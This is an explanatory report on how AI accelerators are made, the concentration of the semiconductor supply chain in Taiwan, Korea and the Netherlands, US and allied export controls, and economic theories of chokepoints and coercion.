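# Semiconductor supply-chain concentration and export controls: how restrictions affect alliances and rival chip producers

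## How AI chips are made and how their export is controlled

An AI accelerator is a chip built to train or run AI models. The most advanced accelerators depend on a handful of firms in Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Japan and the United States. Since 2018, the US government has used that dependence to limit what Chinese companies can buy. It does so through export controls, which forbid selling or transferring an item to certain buyers or places without a government licence. Critics claim that these controls shift demand and money to rival producers, above all in China, and that they divide the United States from the countries whose cooperation it needs. Whether either claim is true depends on details of how chips are made and what the law covers at each stage.

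### From design to data centre

Nvidia's engineers in California design the B300, the AI accelerator in the company's GB300 systems, using specialised software, most of it from the American firms Synopsys and Cadence and from Siemens of Germany. Google, Amazon and AMD in the United States and Huawei in China also design accelerators. Most of these companies own no chip factory, so they send their designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly every leading accelerator, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Most of TSMC's plants are in Taiwan, though it is investing in others in Arizona, Japan and Germany.

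Fabrication begins with a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. The foundry coats it with photoresist, a light-sensitive film, and projects a circuit pattern onto the film from a template called a mask. It then washes away part of the film and etches the bare areas or deposits new material on them. The foundry repeats this cycle dozens of times to build up the circuit layer by layer, then cuts the wafer into separate dies. Each generation of chipmaking technology is called a process node, and a smaller number means a more advanced one. TSMC makes Nvidia's B300 chip on its 4-nanometre node. ASML in the Netherlands builds the lithography machines that project the pattern. Tokyo Electron in Japan sells equipment that applies and develops the photoresist, and Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States sell tools for depositing and etching.

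A processor die also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips that sits beside it and feeds it data quickly. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most of it. The B300 carries 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as Nvidia's earlier H200. Memory is now the most expensive part of an accelerator. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) puts it at about two-thirds of what Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon were spending on chip components by the end of 2025.

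The memory makers ship their stacks to TSMC for advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory into one unit. In TSMC's version, CoWoS, the processor die and memory stacks lie side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with very fine wiring. Conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between them, so an accelerator maker with plenty of dies and memory can still run short of finished chips if advanced packaging capacity is short.

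The finished package goes to a company that builds servers. According to *Business*, a chapter of NVIDIA's annual report, the company's direct customers include equipment manufacturers, system integrators and distributors, and its data-centre products typically reach customers as whole racks, subsystems or modules. Foxconn and Wistron, both Taiwanese, have set up server assembly in Texas. The servers then go to a data centre, which may be in yet another country. Its owner can use the chips or rent them out over a network. This remote access lets a customer in one country use chips in another without importing them.

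### One chip, several jurisdictions

In July 2026 TSMC produced some of the first GB300 processors at its Arizona plant. Saleem (2026) reported in *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21* that they still had to go to Taiwan for CoWoS packaging before server makers could use them. A processor designed in California and made in Arizona is therefore packaged with its memory in Taiwan, then shipped back across the Pacific if the server factory is in Texas.

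Each time goods cross a border, the government of the place they leave can require an export licence. US law also covers re-exports, meaning shipments from one foreign country to another, and some transfers within a foreign country. An accelerator shipped from Taiwan to a server factory in Mexico and then to a data centre in Malaysia can therefore come under Taiwanese law on the first leg and US law on both.

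TSMC intends to shorten the route and has raised its planned US spending to $265 billion. TechSpot's *TSMC plans include at least four more 2nm fabs* (2026) reports that the Arizona site could eventually hold ten fabrication plants and two packaging plants, although TSMC has given no construction timetable for the latest additions. Even if all these plants were running, the chips would still depend on Dutch lithography machines and, for the most part, on Korean memory.

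### Why the machines and their upkeep matter

Governments that want to limit another country's computing power have controlled exports of both accelerators and chipmaking machines. A shipment of accelerators gives the buyer a fixed amount of computing power, while chipmaking machines let the buyer produce chips for years.

Lithography gets the most attention because it largely determines how fine a pattern a factory can print. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5-nanometre light, and only ASML makes them for commercial use. ASML and Nikon of Japan sell immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which use 193-nanometre light and a film of water between the lens and the wafer. A factory without EUV can still reach some advanced nodes by exposing a layer several times on immersion DUV machines. This costs more and tends to ruin more chips, but it works well enough that governments have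 extended controls from EUV to the better DUV models. The Dutch government announced restrictions on ASML's exports in 2023 and later expanded them, according to The Independent's *ASML made record $11.5 billion profit in 2025 thanks to AI-driven demand*.

ASML's lithography machines contain parts and technology from several countries, so more than one government may be able to restrict their export by law. The company had 5,100 suppliers in 2025 and sites in Asia, Europe and about a dozen American states, according to its *Strategic report*.

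After delivery, a lithography machine still depends on its maker for spare parts, software and visits from trained engineers, and the maker can also upgrade it at the customer's site. *Message from our CFO, Roger Dassen* reports that ASML upgraded a significant number of EUV machines this way in 2025, enough to shift a substantial portion of EUV revenue from new systems to machines already installed. The gains can be large. ASML's current mainstream EUV model processes 230 wafers an hour, compared with 160 for its predecessor. A ban on sales leaves the machines already in a factory running, but a ban on servicing gradually affects them as parts wear out and are not replaced.

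### The legal tools

The US controls chip exports through the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. The basic tool is the licence requirement. Whether a shipment needs a licence depends on its classification number on BIS's list of controlled goods, software and technology, and on the destination, end user and end use. BIS reviews applications under a stated policy. Under a "presumption of denial", the applicant should expect a refusal, while "case-by-case review" leaves the outcome open. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved exports of the H200 chip to China from the presumption of denial to case-by-case review, subject to conditions, but the seller still needs a licence.

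The Entity List applies a licence requirement to named buyers. The first list dates from 1997 and covered buyers involved in weapons of mass destruction, according to *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. BIS has since widened the grounds to any activity contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests, and by the study's count it has listed 425 Chinese entities. One is Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest chipmaker, which BIS listed for its activities with the Chinese military-industrial complex. BIS applies a presumption of denial to applications to sell SMIC items needed only for production at 10 nanometres or below. A seller may need a licence to ship SMIC a tool that it could send to another Chinese factory without one. BIS also keeps an Unverified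 List of buyers whose use of American goods it could not confirm. If it cannot complete a check within 60 days, it starts moving the buyer to the Entity List.

Performance thresholds determine which chips count as advanced. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers in each operation. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. The second measure is performance density, which National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026) defines as TPP divided by the area in square millimetres of the chip's logic dies, counting only dies with modern, non-planar transistors. The top US category covers a chip in either of two cases, as Mondaq's *Commerce Imposes Sweeping New Rule Restricting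 Exports Of AI Chips* (2025) sets out:

- TPP of 4,800 or more; or
- TPP of 1,600 or more, together with a performance density of 5.92 or more.

The density test is meant to stop buyers from linking many small, efficient chips into a system as powerful as one built from large chips. A chip with a TPP of 2,000 on a die of 400 square millimetres has a density of 5.0 and falls outside the top category, though a less strict one may still apply. On a die of 300 square millimetres, its density is about 6.7, and the top category covers it. The European Union uses the same measures with somewhat different cut-offs. Its main threshold is a TPP of 6,000, and in November 2026 it added data-centre chips with a TPP between 1,600 and 6,000 and a density of at least 5.92.

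Export controls that applied only to goods leaving the United States would miss most AI accelerators, which TSMC makes in Taiwan. The foreign direct product rule therefore extends US licensing to certain goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* sets out several versions of the rule, most of which combine two tests.

An item must pass two tests to come under US jurisdiction. The first concerns production. An item passes if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant where some essential piece of equipment is itself such a product, wherever that equipment was built. Testing equipment counts, and for buyers on the Entity List even an unfinished wafer can be a covered item. The second test concerns the item's destination, recipient or use, and often depends on what the seller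 knows. If an item passes both tests, BIS's other rules determine whether it needs a licence.

BIS first aimed this rule at a specific company, Huawei, and in 2022 used the same method against Chinese organisations in advanced computing, according to Learn Export Compliance's *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule*. In October 2023 it added two Chinese developers of advanced chips and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, to the Entity List with a footnote that triggers the rule. Foundries making chips for them then needed a BIS licence to deliver, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. A Taiwanese foundry that uses American etching machines therefore needs a US licence to deliver chips to these customers, even if the chips have never been in the United States. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote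 Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that an advanced chip subject to the rule remains subject to it inside a foreign-made board or server.

Under the de minimis rule, a foreign-made product can instead come under US jurisdiction because it contains controlled American parts or software, but only if these exceed a certain share of its value. BIS's *§ 734.4 De minimis U.S. content* sets that share at 25 per cent for most destinations and 10 per cent for a few, such as Iran and North Korea. If a Japanese machine worth $10 million contains $2 million of controlled American parts, the share is 20 per cent. Under the general rule, its maker could ship it to China without regard to US law, but not to Iran.

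However, BIS has set the level at zero for some equipment. Certain chipmaking machines bound for China come under US law if they contain an American-made integrated circuit of a listed type, whatever its value, unless another provision exempts the shipment. A zero level also applies to some lithography equipment for advanced chip production, but only if the country that first exports the machine does not already control it. Japan has controlled exports of this equipment since July 2023.

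The Wassenaar Arrangement is the main forum in which governments coordinate export control lists for weapons and for dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. *Multilateral Export Control and Non-Proliferation Regimes*, by the US Defense Department agency DTSA, counts 42 participating states. They include the United States, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, but not Taiwan or China. Members agree on the lists, and each then writes them into its own law. NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement* describes it as a voluntary association with no treaty or formal means of enforcing compliance, and the Arrangement itself leaves implementation to "national discretion".

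Changes to the lists require consensus, so any member can block them. Russia is a member, and in 2024 the European Commission cited reports that it had blocked controls on emerging technologies. EU states have since agreed on some controls outside the forum. The EU's November 2026 update relaxed limits on industrial lasers following decisions in the international regimes. It also added entries for data-centre chips and EUV-related equipment, which came from separate commitments by EU member states.

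### Timeline

- **April 2018:** The Commerce Department bars US firms from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, for breaching a sanctions settlement; it lifts the ban in July.
- **May 2019:** BIS adds Huawei to the Entity List over alleged violations of US sanctions on Iran.
- **May 2020:** BIS extends the foreign direct product rule to chips that foreign foundries make to Huawei's designs, and widens it again in August.
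- **October 2022:** BIS restricts exports to China of advanced computing chips and of equipment for making advanced chips.
- **October 2023:** BIS tightens both sets of rules and adds the density test, in order, BIS states, to limit China's ability to buy or manufacture chips "critical for military advantage".
- **December 2024:** BIS adds 140 entities to the Entity List and issues new rules on chipmaking equipment and HBM, as *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024) and Federal Register's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) record.
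- **January 2025:** BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licence requirement for advanced AI chips with exclusions for 18 allies and partners.
- **December 2025:** President Trump announces that approved Chinese customers may buy the H200, with 25 per cent of the revenue going to the US government, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*.
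- **November 2026:** BIS imposes controls on remote access through foreign data centres and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) sets out.

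## Concentration: what the market shares measure

A market is concentrated when a few suppliers account for most of its sales. Economists usually measure concentration by firm, but for export controls the country matters too, because a government can give orders only to companies and factories subject to its laws. Each production step has its own suppliers, so a single figure for the whole chip industry would be of little use.

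The market for high-bandwidth memory recently became less concentrated by firm but more concentrated by country. EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) gives SK Hynix 50 per cent of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33 and Micron 18, which adds up to 101 because of rounding. A quarter earlier, SK Hynix had 58 per cent and the other two had 21 each. South Korea's share rose from 79 per cent to about 82 because Samsung took share from Micron as well as from SK Hynix. Buyers therefore became less dependent on SK Hynix but slightly more exposed to a war or an export ban in Korea.

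Samsung may since have taken the lead. 권 (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, reports an estimate by the investment firm Bernstein that Samsung sold $8.7 billion of HBM in the third quarter and SK Hynix $7.6 billion. Bernstein inferred these figures from Korean export statistics by region, so they are rough. Both companies are South Korean, so a change of leader would not move the business to another country.

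A company can also have factories outside its home country. TSMC's output in Arizona is Taiwanese by headquarters and American by location, and an earthquake in Taiwan would not disrupt it. Market trackers mostly report sales by company, so the country shares below assign each company's sales to the country where it has its headquarters.

Measured concentration depends as much on the production step as on the place. HBM is a form of DRAM, the working memory of computers, and China has a sizeable producer in DRAM as a whole, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT). The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026) puts CXMT at 9 per cent of DRAM revenue, behind Samsung at 38, SK Hynix at 29 and Micron at 21. CXMT has no visible share in the HBM figures. Concentration in lithography also depends on the type of machine, with one seller in EUV and two in immersion DUV.

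### Putting a number on it

The standard summary measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share. Squaring gives large firms extra weight. A market of ten firms with 10 per cent each has an index of 1,000, and a monopoly has an index of 10,000.

For the third quarter of 2026, the market tracker Counterpoint Research gives TSMC 75 per cent of foundry revenue, Samsung 6.4, China's SMIC 5, Taiwan's UMC 4 and the American firm GlobalFoundries 3. The index is then:

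75² + 6.4² + 5² + 4² + 3² = 5,625 + 41 + 25 + 16 + 9 = 5,716

Smaller foundries hold the remaining 7 per cent or so. If none of them is larger than GlobalFoundries, they add fewer than 20 points, so the total is about 5,720, nearly all of it from TSMC.

In their 2023 Merger Guidelines, the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission call a market highly concentrated when the index exceeds 1,800. The foundry market scores more than three times that. The agencies use the threshold to decide which mergers to challenge, and TSMC did not reach its position by merger, so the comparison gives only a sense of scale.

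Accelerators need advanced nodes, and analysts often put TSMC's share of them at around 90 per cent. That share alone contributes 8,100 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, and the total would reach 8,200 if a single competitor held the rest.

| Market | Largest firm | Index by firm | Largest country |
|---|---|---|---|
| All foundry work, Q3 2026 | TSMC, 75% | about 5,720 | Taiwan, at least 79% |
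| Advanced nodes | TSMC, about 90% | 8,100–8,200 | Taiwan, about 90% |
| HBM, Q2 2026 | SK Hynix, 50% | about 3,900 | South Korea, about 82% |
| All DRAM, Q3 2026 | Samsung, 38% | about 2,800 | South Korea, 67% |
| EUV lithography | ASML, 100% | 10,000 | Netherlands, 100% |

Every market in the table, including ordinary DRAM, is above the agencies' threshold. Immersion DUV would be too, since a market with two sellers cannot score below 5,000. Whether these shares give a government power over buyers depends on what alternatives the buyers have.

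Foundry concentration has risen quickly while US export controls were in force. Counterpoint Research put TSMC's share at 65 per cent in the second quarter of 2024, which gives a concentration index of about 4,420. SMIC's share slipped from 6 per cent to 5 over the same period, even though its revenue repeatedly reached record highs. Counterpoint attributes TSMC's latest gain to its new 2-nanometre node, fully booked 3-nanometre lines and more CoWoS capacity, all of which relate to AI demand outside China.

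The controls may have helped Chinese chipmakers even if their share of the world foundry market fell. That market grew by 36 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, so a company could expand fast at home and still lose share. Accelerator sales inside China are a better test of whether the controls helped.

### Why TSMC has 44, 75 or 90 per cent

Published figures for TSMC's share differ by a factor of two because they divide by different totals.

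Counterpoint's 75 per cent is a share of foundry revenue. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) puts TSMC's share at 72.5 per cent in the second quarter, close to Counterpoint's 73 per cent for the same quarter. These revenue totals exclude most of the chips that companies such as Intel make for themselves.

The lowest figure for TSMC's share is the research firm IDC's forecast of 44 per cent for 2026 (Zeng, 2026, *AI Compute Boom Propels Foundry 2.0 Market to USD 360 billion*). IDC's "Foundry 2.0" market includes foundries, companies that make their own non-memory chips, specialist packaging and testing firms, and mask makers. IDC calls the 44 per cent a foundry share, but it appears to be a share of this wider market. Forty-four per cent of $360 billion is $158 billion, which is close to what TSMC's revenue would be if it grew from about $122 billion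 in 2025 by just over 30 per cent, as the company was forecasting in the spring.

The figure of about 90 per cent covers only manufacturing capacity at advanced nodes, and it is less certain than the others. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which documents its estimates of chip component supply, warns that analysts may be including 7-nanometre capacity in the figure. Epoch AI therefore uses a range of 85 to 95 per cent for 5 nanometres and below. With that range, the index could be anywhere from about 7,200 to 9,050.

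The advanced-node figure is the relevant one for an accelerator designer, who can't use a plant that makes car chips at 28 nanometres. A carmaker can choose from many more foundries, so for a carmaker even 75 per cent overstates TSMC's position. TSMC's share of revenue is also higher than its share of wafers, because it sells most of the expensive ones. Epoch AI estimates that a 3-nanometre wafer sells for about $20,000, several times the price of one on an old node.

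### Packaging, memory and the bottleneck

Analysts cannot tell from a supplier's market share which component is holding back production. It helps to know who uses each component and how much is left over. Epoch AI estimated both for 2025, looking at Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, the four largest American accelerator designers.

Companies do not publish these quantities, so the researchers estimated supply and demand separately. For logic wafers, which are cut into processor dies, they started from TSMC's reported revenue for each node. In the fourth quarter of 2025 TSMC earned $8.01 billion from 3-nanometre wafers. At $20,000 each, that is about 400,000 wafers, and dividing by TSMC's assumed 90 per cent share gives a world total of about 445,000. For CoWoS they used analysts' reports of TSMC's monthly capacity, which roughly doubled during 2025. For HBM they used the memory makers' revenue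 and market shares to estimate a market of about $35 billion.

Demand is calculated by adding the estimated sales of each accelerator to the chips still in inventory, then multiplying by the silicon, packaging and memory that each one needs, with an allowance for units that fail. The dates are moved back because a foundry finishes a die about ten weeks before the accelerator is sold. Many of the inputs are uncertain, so the calculation was run 10,000 times with values drawn from plausible ranges.

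The four designers used over 90 per cent of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM, but only about 12 per cent of advanced logic wafers. The more detailed *Methodology* puts these shares slightly lower, at 87 per cent of CoWoS, 90 per cent of HBM and 10 per cent of logic.

Judging by these numbers, packaging and memory seem to have held back accelerator production in 2025. A designer that wanted more logic wafers could try to outbid phone makers, since Apple alone probably used more 3-nanometre wafers than all four accelerator designers together. But hardly anyone outside AI was using CoWoS or HBM, so there was little capacity to win from other buyers. The tightest constraint also moved from packaging to memory during the year. By Epoch AI's estimate, the four designers' share of CoWoS fell from 99 per cent in the first quarter to 84 per cent in the fourth, as TSMC added capacity. Their share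 of HBM rose from about two-thirds in 2024 to 97 per cent at the end of 2025.

Accelerator designers would buy most HBM even in a glut, because almost no other product needs it, so their high share does not prove a shortage. Better evidence is that SK Hynix and Micron had sold out for the year and that TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, repeatedly described CoWoS as sold out. By mid-2026 logic was also short. TrendForce reported that TSMC's 5-, 4- and 3-nanometre lines were fully booked. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei told analysts that tight packaging capacity was limiting customers' growth.

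The American designers' share of HBM supply grew partly because export controls shut Chinese competitors out of the market. In the last quarter of 2024, just before US restrictions on HBM sales to China took effect, buyers other than the four designers took about 36 per cent of supply, or $2.65 billion. The next quarter they took 15 per cent. Epoch AI links the high fourth-quarter figure to Chinese stockpiling and cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Samsung shipped around 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese companies in December 2024 alone.

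CoWoS is TSMC's own packaging process, so its share is 100% by definition, and nearly all high-end accelerators use it. There are some signs that this concentration is easing. According to Zeng, TSMC is passing more of the later packaging and testing steps to ASE, another Taiwanese company. Some accelerator designers are also considering a rival packaging technology from Intel. Wei welcomed their interest because Intel's technology would let TSMC sell more wafers.

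### Why the leaders stay ahead

The first barrier for a competitor is the cost of building fabs. TSMC plans to spend between $60 billion and $64 billion on plant and equipment in 2026, 70 to 80 per cent of it on advanced nodes. Samsung's foundry business, the nearest competitor, had revenue of $3.26 billion in the second quarter, or about $13 billion at an annual rate. TSMC's planned investment is nearly five times that. A foundry has to buy its lithography machines before it can sell any wafers, and the fewer it sells, the more of that cost it has to recover from each wafer.

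Yield, the proportion of dies on a wafer that work, has probably been a bigger problem for Samsung than money, since the company makes enormous profits from memory. Suppose a wafer costs $20,000 and has room for 60 large dies. At a yield of 85 per cent, the foundry gets 51 good dies at a cost of $392 each. At 50 per cent, it gets 30 at $667 each. Both yields are within the range that Epoch AI considers typical of advanced nodes. In every quarterly note from the third quarter of 2025 to the third quarter of 2026, Counterpoint Research says that Samsung must improve yield on its 2-nanometre process.

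Yield improves with practice. Engineers run wafers, test the dies, trace the faults and adjust the process, so the foundry with the most orders gets the most chances to learn. Its costs then fall, which brings in more orders.

Customers are also slow to switch foundries. A designer fits its chip to one foundry's process, runs test chips and reserves capacity years ahead. Switching means repeating much of this work. Wei told analysts that it takes about five years to get from choosing a technology to high-volume production. TSMC has also made it easier to stay. Its A13 process, due in 2029, will accept designs made under the rules for A14, due in 2028. Wei has an interest in telling investors that customers cannot leave, but Samsung's slow progress supports the claim.

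Market share can shift faster in memory than in foundry. HBM stacks follow a common industry standard, so an accelerator designer can approve two or three suppliers for the same chip. When technical problems delayed customers' approval of SK Hynix's newest generation, HBM4, Samsung was already shipping its own HBM4. Samsung's share of HBM revenue rose by 12 percentage points in one quarter, while TSMC took more than two years to gain 10 points in foundry.

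TSMC's position could still weaken. Zeng notes that Samsung has a $16.5 billion contract with Tesla and an order for an Nvidia accelerator, and that large American companies are evaluating a version of Intel's most advanced process, 18A. If Wei is right about lead times, such decisions will take years to show up fully in market shares.

### New factories outside Taiwan

TSMC is building abroad, with subsidies and under political pressure to do so. Its main overseas sites are at very different stages.

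| Site | Process | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona, first plant | 4 nm | In volume production since late 2024 |
| Arizona, second plant | 3 nm | Installing equipment; volume production due in Q3 2027 |
| Arizona, third plant | 2 nm class | Could contribute from 2028 |
| Japan, first plant | Older nodes, for image sensors | In production |
| Japan, second plant | 3 nm | Volume production due in 2028 |
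| Germany (Dresden) | Down to 12 nm | Equipment due in the second half of 2027 |

The date for the first Arizona plant comes from IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase*, and the date for the second comes from The Korea Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion in US chipmaking push* (2026). 周's *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心* gives 2028 as the earliest date for the third, which is earlier than TSMC's previous target. The Japanese schedule comes from TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

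Only plants that make chips at 4 nanometres or below affect the supply of accelerators. TSMC's Dresden factory will mostly serve carmakers. TSMC owns 70 per cent of it, Bosch, Infineon and NXP own 10 per cent each, and the German government is paying half of the €10 billion cost, according to dpa-AFX's *Richtfest für neue Dresdner ESMC-Mikrochip-Fabrik* (2026). GlobalFoundries is expanding in the same city to 1.1 million wafers a year. Berliner Zeitung's *Richtfest bei Globalfoundries in Dresden* reports that the company plans to start making chips with 7-nanometre-class performance there in 2028, but for cars, robots and drones.

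Volumes are harder to establish than dates. TSMC is aiming for what it calls a Gigafab cluster in Arizona, with capacity of at least 100,000 wafers a month, according to SemiWiki's *World's top chipmaker plans to secure land in Arizona beyond $165bn investment*. For comparison, Zeng puts TSMC's target for 3-nanometre capacity alone at 165,000 wafers a month.

Taiwan, meanwhile, is getting more new capacity than the rest of the world. *台积电法说会* (张) reports from TSMC's October call that the company will build 13 advanced plants in Taiwan over the next several years and five or six abroad. TSMC also starts each new node in Taiwan, because production engineers need to work closely with the research teams. The 3-nanometre node went into production there at the end of 2022 and will reach Arizona almost five years later. The overseas plants also cost more to run, and TSMC expects them to reduce its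 gross margin by 2 to 3 percentage points at first and 3 to 4 points later. It can afford this because its margin was nearly 68 per cent in the second quarter of 2026.

### If Taiwan's output stopped

The best-known estimates of what the world would lose differ enormously because they assume different events. In 2021, Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' lobby, estimated that electronics makers would lose about $490 billion in revenue if Taiwan's foundries produced nothing for a year and everything else continued as normal. They also estimated that if the shutdown were permanent, replacing the capacity elsewhere would take at least three years and $350 billion.

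In 2024, Bloomberg Economics published a much larger estimate, putting the cost of a war over Taiwan that drew in the United States at about $10 trillion, or 10 per cent of world output. It estimated the cost of a Chinese blockade at about 5 per cent in the first year. These totals include disrupted shipping, sanctions and tariffs between the great powers, and a shock to financial markets, so they do not measure the cost of losing the chips alone.

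The 2021 figure is closer to what a stoppage in chipmaking alone would cost, but it is out of date. TSMC's revenue was about $57 billion that year. Its results for the first three quarters of 2026 and its fourth-quarter forecast total about $176 billion, and far more investment now depends on its most advanced products. An updated estimate would almost certainly be higher, although some of the revenue increase comes from higher prices.

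The loss of AI accelerators would be nearly total at first. Samsung and Intel could take over some designs, but only after customers had adapted them. Dies made in Arizona would be held up without Taiwanese packaging, because few plants elsewhere could package them.

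## Chokepoints: when concentration gives a government leverage

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is partly named after the economist Albert Hirschman, who devised it to study the power of countries rather than firms. In 1945 he published a book on how Nazi Germany had arranged its trade to gain leverage over its neighbours. The trade benefited both sides, but the neighbours stood to lose more if it stopped. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) recounts Hirschman's view that a country's dependence was determined by how well it could find other sellers and buyers.

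Market share alone does not settle that. A supplier with 90 per cent of a market has little hold over its customers if a competitor can quickly take over its orders. A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain that buyers cannot avoid or replace soon and that a government can close. For a product to qualify, four things have to be true:

- Buyers have no near substitute.
- A new supplier would need years to enter the market.
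- A government has legal authority over the supplier, or over something the supplier cannot do without.
- That government will accept the cost of closing the step, including lost sales and retaliation.

EUV lithography comes closest to meeting all four. ASML is the only seller, the Dutch government can refuse it an export licence, and the United States has its own leverage because the machines contain American parts. ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China, so the ban took away only future sales. EUV is weakest on substitution, because immersion DUV machines can partly replace it. Governments therefore had to control the better DUV models too, which ASML was already selling to China in large numbers.

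High-bandwidth memory is also a chokepoint for now. The US applies its controls to the Korean makers' factories through the foreign direct product rule. Withholding this memory from China has cost suppliers little, because SK Hynix and Micron had sold out and could sell any withheld stack to someone else. In a glut, losing Chinese customers would hurt the Korean companies much more.

Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron lead the market for etching tools, but the Chinese firms AMEC and Naura already sell tools for many etching steps. Only the most demanding steps are still chokepoints, and restricting exports of the tools for those steps would cost the American and Japanese makers sales in China, one of their largest markets.

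Even a commodity chip, such as a diode that costs a few cents, can be a chokepoint for a few weeks, though not for a few years. Many companies make equivalents, so it should meet almost none of the criteria for a chokepoint. But carmakers have to test a replacement part before they use it, and a missing diode can stop an assembly line in the meantime.

### Watching a network and cutting access to it

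Companies often create chokepoints without meaning to. In *Weaponized interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) observe that global networks tend to grow around a few hubs. New users join the service that already has the most users, and its operator learns faster because it handles more business. Centralising also saves everyone money. A government with authority over the hub can then use it against other countries, which Farrell and Newman call "weaponized interdependence".

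A government can use a hub as leverage in two ways. The "panopticon effect" lets it gather information from whatever passes through the hub. The name comes from Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people can observe everyone else. The "chokepoint effect" lets the government shut others out of the hub. To use either, it needs jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions that can give the necessary orders.

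SWIFT, which banks use to send payment instructions, allows a government both to monitor other countries and to cut them off. By 2016 it connected about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. Because SWIFT is based near Brussels, the United States needs European agreement to use it fully. The internet allows only surveillance. Much of its traffic runs through American companies and exchange points, so the US government can collect information without asking its allies. However, the United States has no domestic institution that could order another country's removal from the network.

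Farrell and Newman mention supply chains only in passing, and chips fit their theory imperfectly. A bank values SWIFT because other banks use it, whereas an EUV machine would print the same patterns if ASML had only one customer. ASML is hard to replace mainly because of what its engineers and suppliers have learned. The theory does apply to surveillance. BIS learns from licence applications what Chinese companies want to buy, and from end-use checks where the goods went. However, cutting off a buyer undermines this surveillance, because the buyer stops applying for licences and looks for suppliers that BIS cannot see.

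### When a target complies

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, set out the economics of such threats. In their model a dominant country, the hegemon, supplies something that foreign firms use. It demands a costly action in return for continued access, such as a payment, a political concession or a switch away from a rival supplier. A firm that refuses loses access. The firm therefore complies only if:

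value with access − cost of complying ≥ value of the best alternative

Suppose a company earns $100 million a year with the hegemon's input and would earn $60 million with the best replacement. The company will accept demands that cost it up to $40 million a year, and that difference is the hegemon's power over it. In the model, the hegemon demands the full $40 million, so the company earns $60 million whether or not it complies.

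This gives the target a strong reason to improve its alternative. If its government subsidises a domestic supplier until the replacement is worth $80 million, the hegemon can demand only $20 million. The company is then $20 million a year better off even if it never buys from the domestic supplier. But the government has to act in advance, because in the model nobody can build a major new industry soon after losing access.

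In the simplest version of the model, every country expects coercion and stops using the hegemon's services altogether, which leaves all of them poorer. Clayton and colleagues call this result stark, and in their fuller version countries still move away from those services, but less sharply. A hegemon can therefore gain by binding itself to rules that limit its demands, because other countries then have less reason to leave.

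A hegemon can also build its power to coerce before a dispute begins, and Becko and O'Connor (2024) study the policies it uses to do so. In the model of Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, one such policy is to subsidise exports. Cheap supplies make foreign firms more dependent on the hegemon and leave alternative suppliers in their own countries too small to be efficient. Buyers would see the low price as an ordinary bargain until the hegemon first made a demand.

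A hegemon's power also depends heavily on the last few points of market share. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World*, argue that controlling 95 per cent of an input gives far more power than controlling 85 per cent. A standard formula shows why. Suppose a buyer loses the suppliers that accounted for a share *s* of its spending on an input. How much its costs rise depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily it can switch between suppliers. With an elasticity of 3, the cost of the input is multiplied by 1/√(1 − *s*):

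| Share of supply lost | Cost of the input is multiplied by |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.4 |
| 85% | 2.6 |
| 95% | 4.5 |
| 99% | 10 |

Raising the hegemon's share of supply from 85 to 95 per cent adds more to the buyer's loss from a cutoff than raising it from zero to 85 per cent. Most of the reduction in the hegemon's power from a new competitor therefore comes while that competitor is still small. The formula assumes that the remaining suppliers can expand without raising prices. Chipmakers cannot do that quickly, so the buyer's loss would at first be greater than the formula implies.

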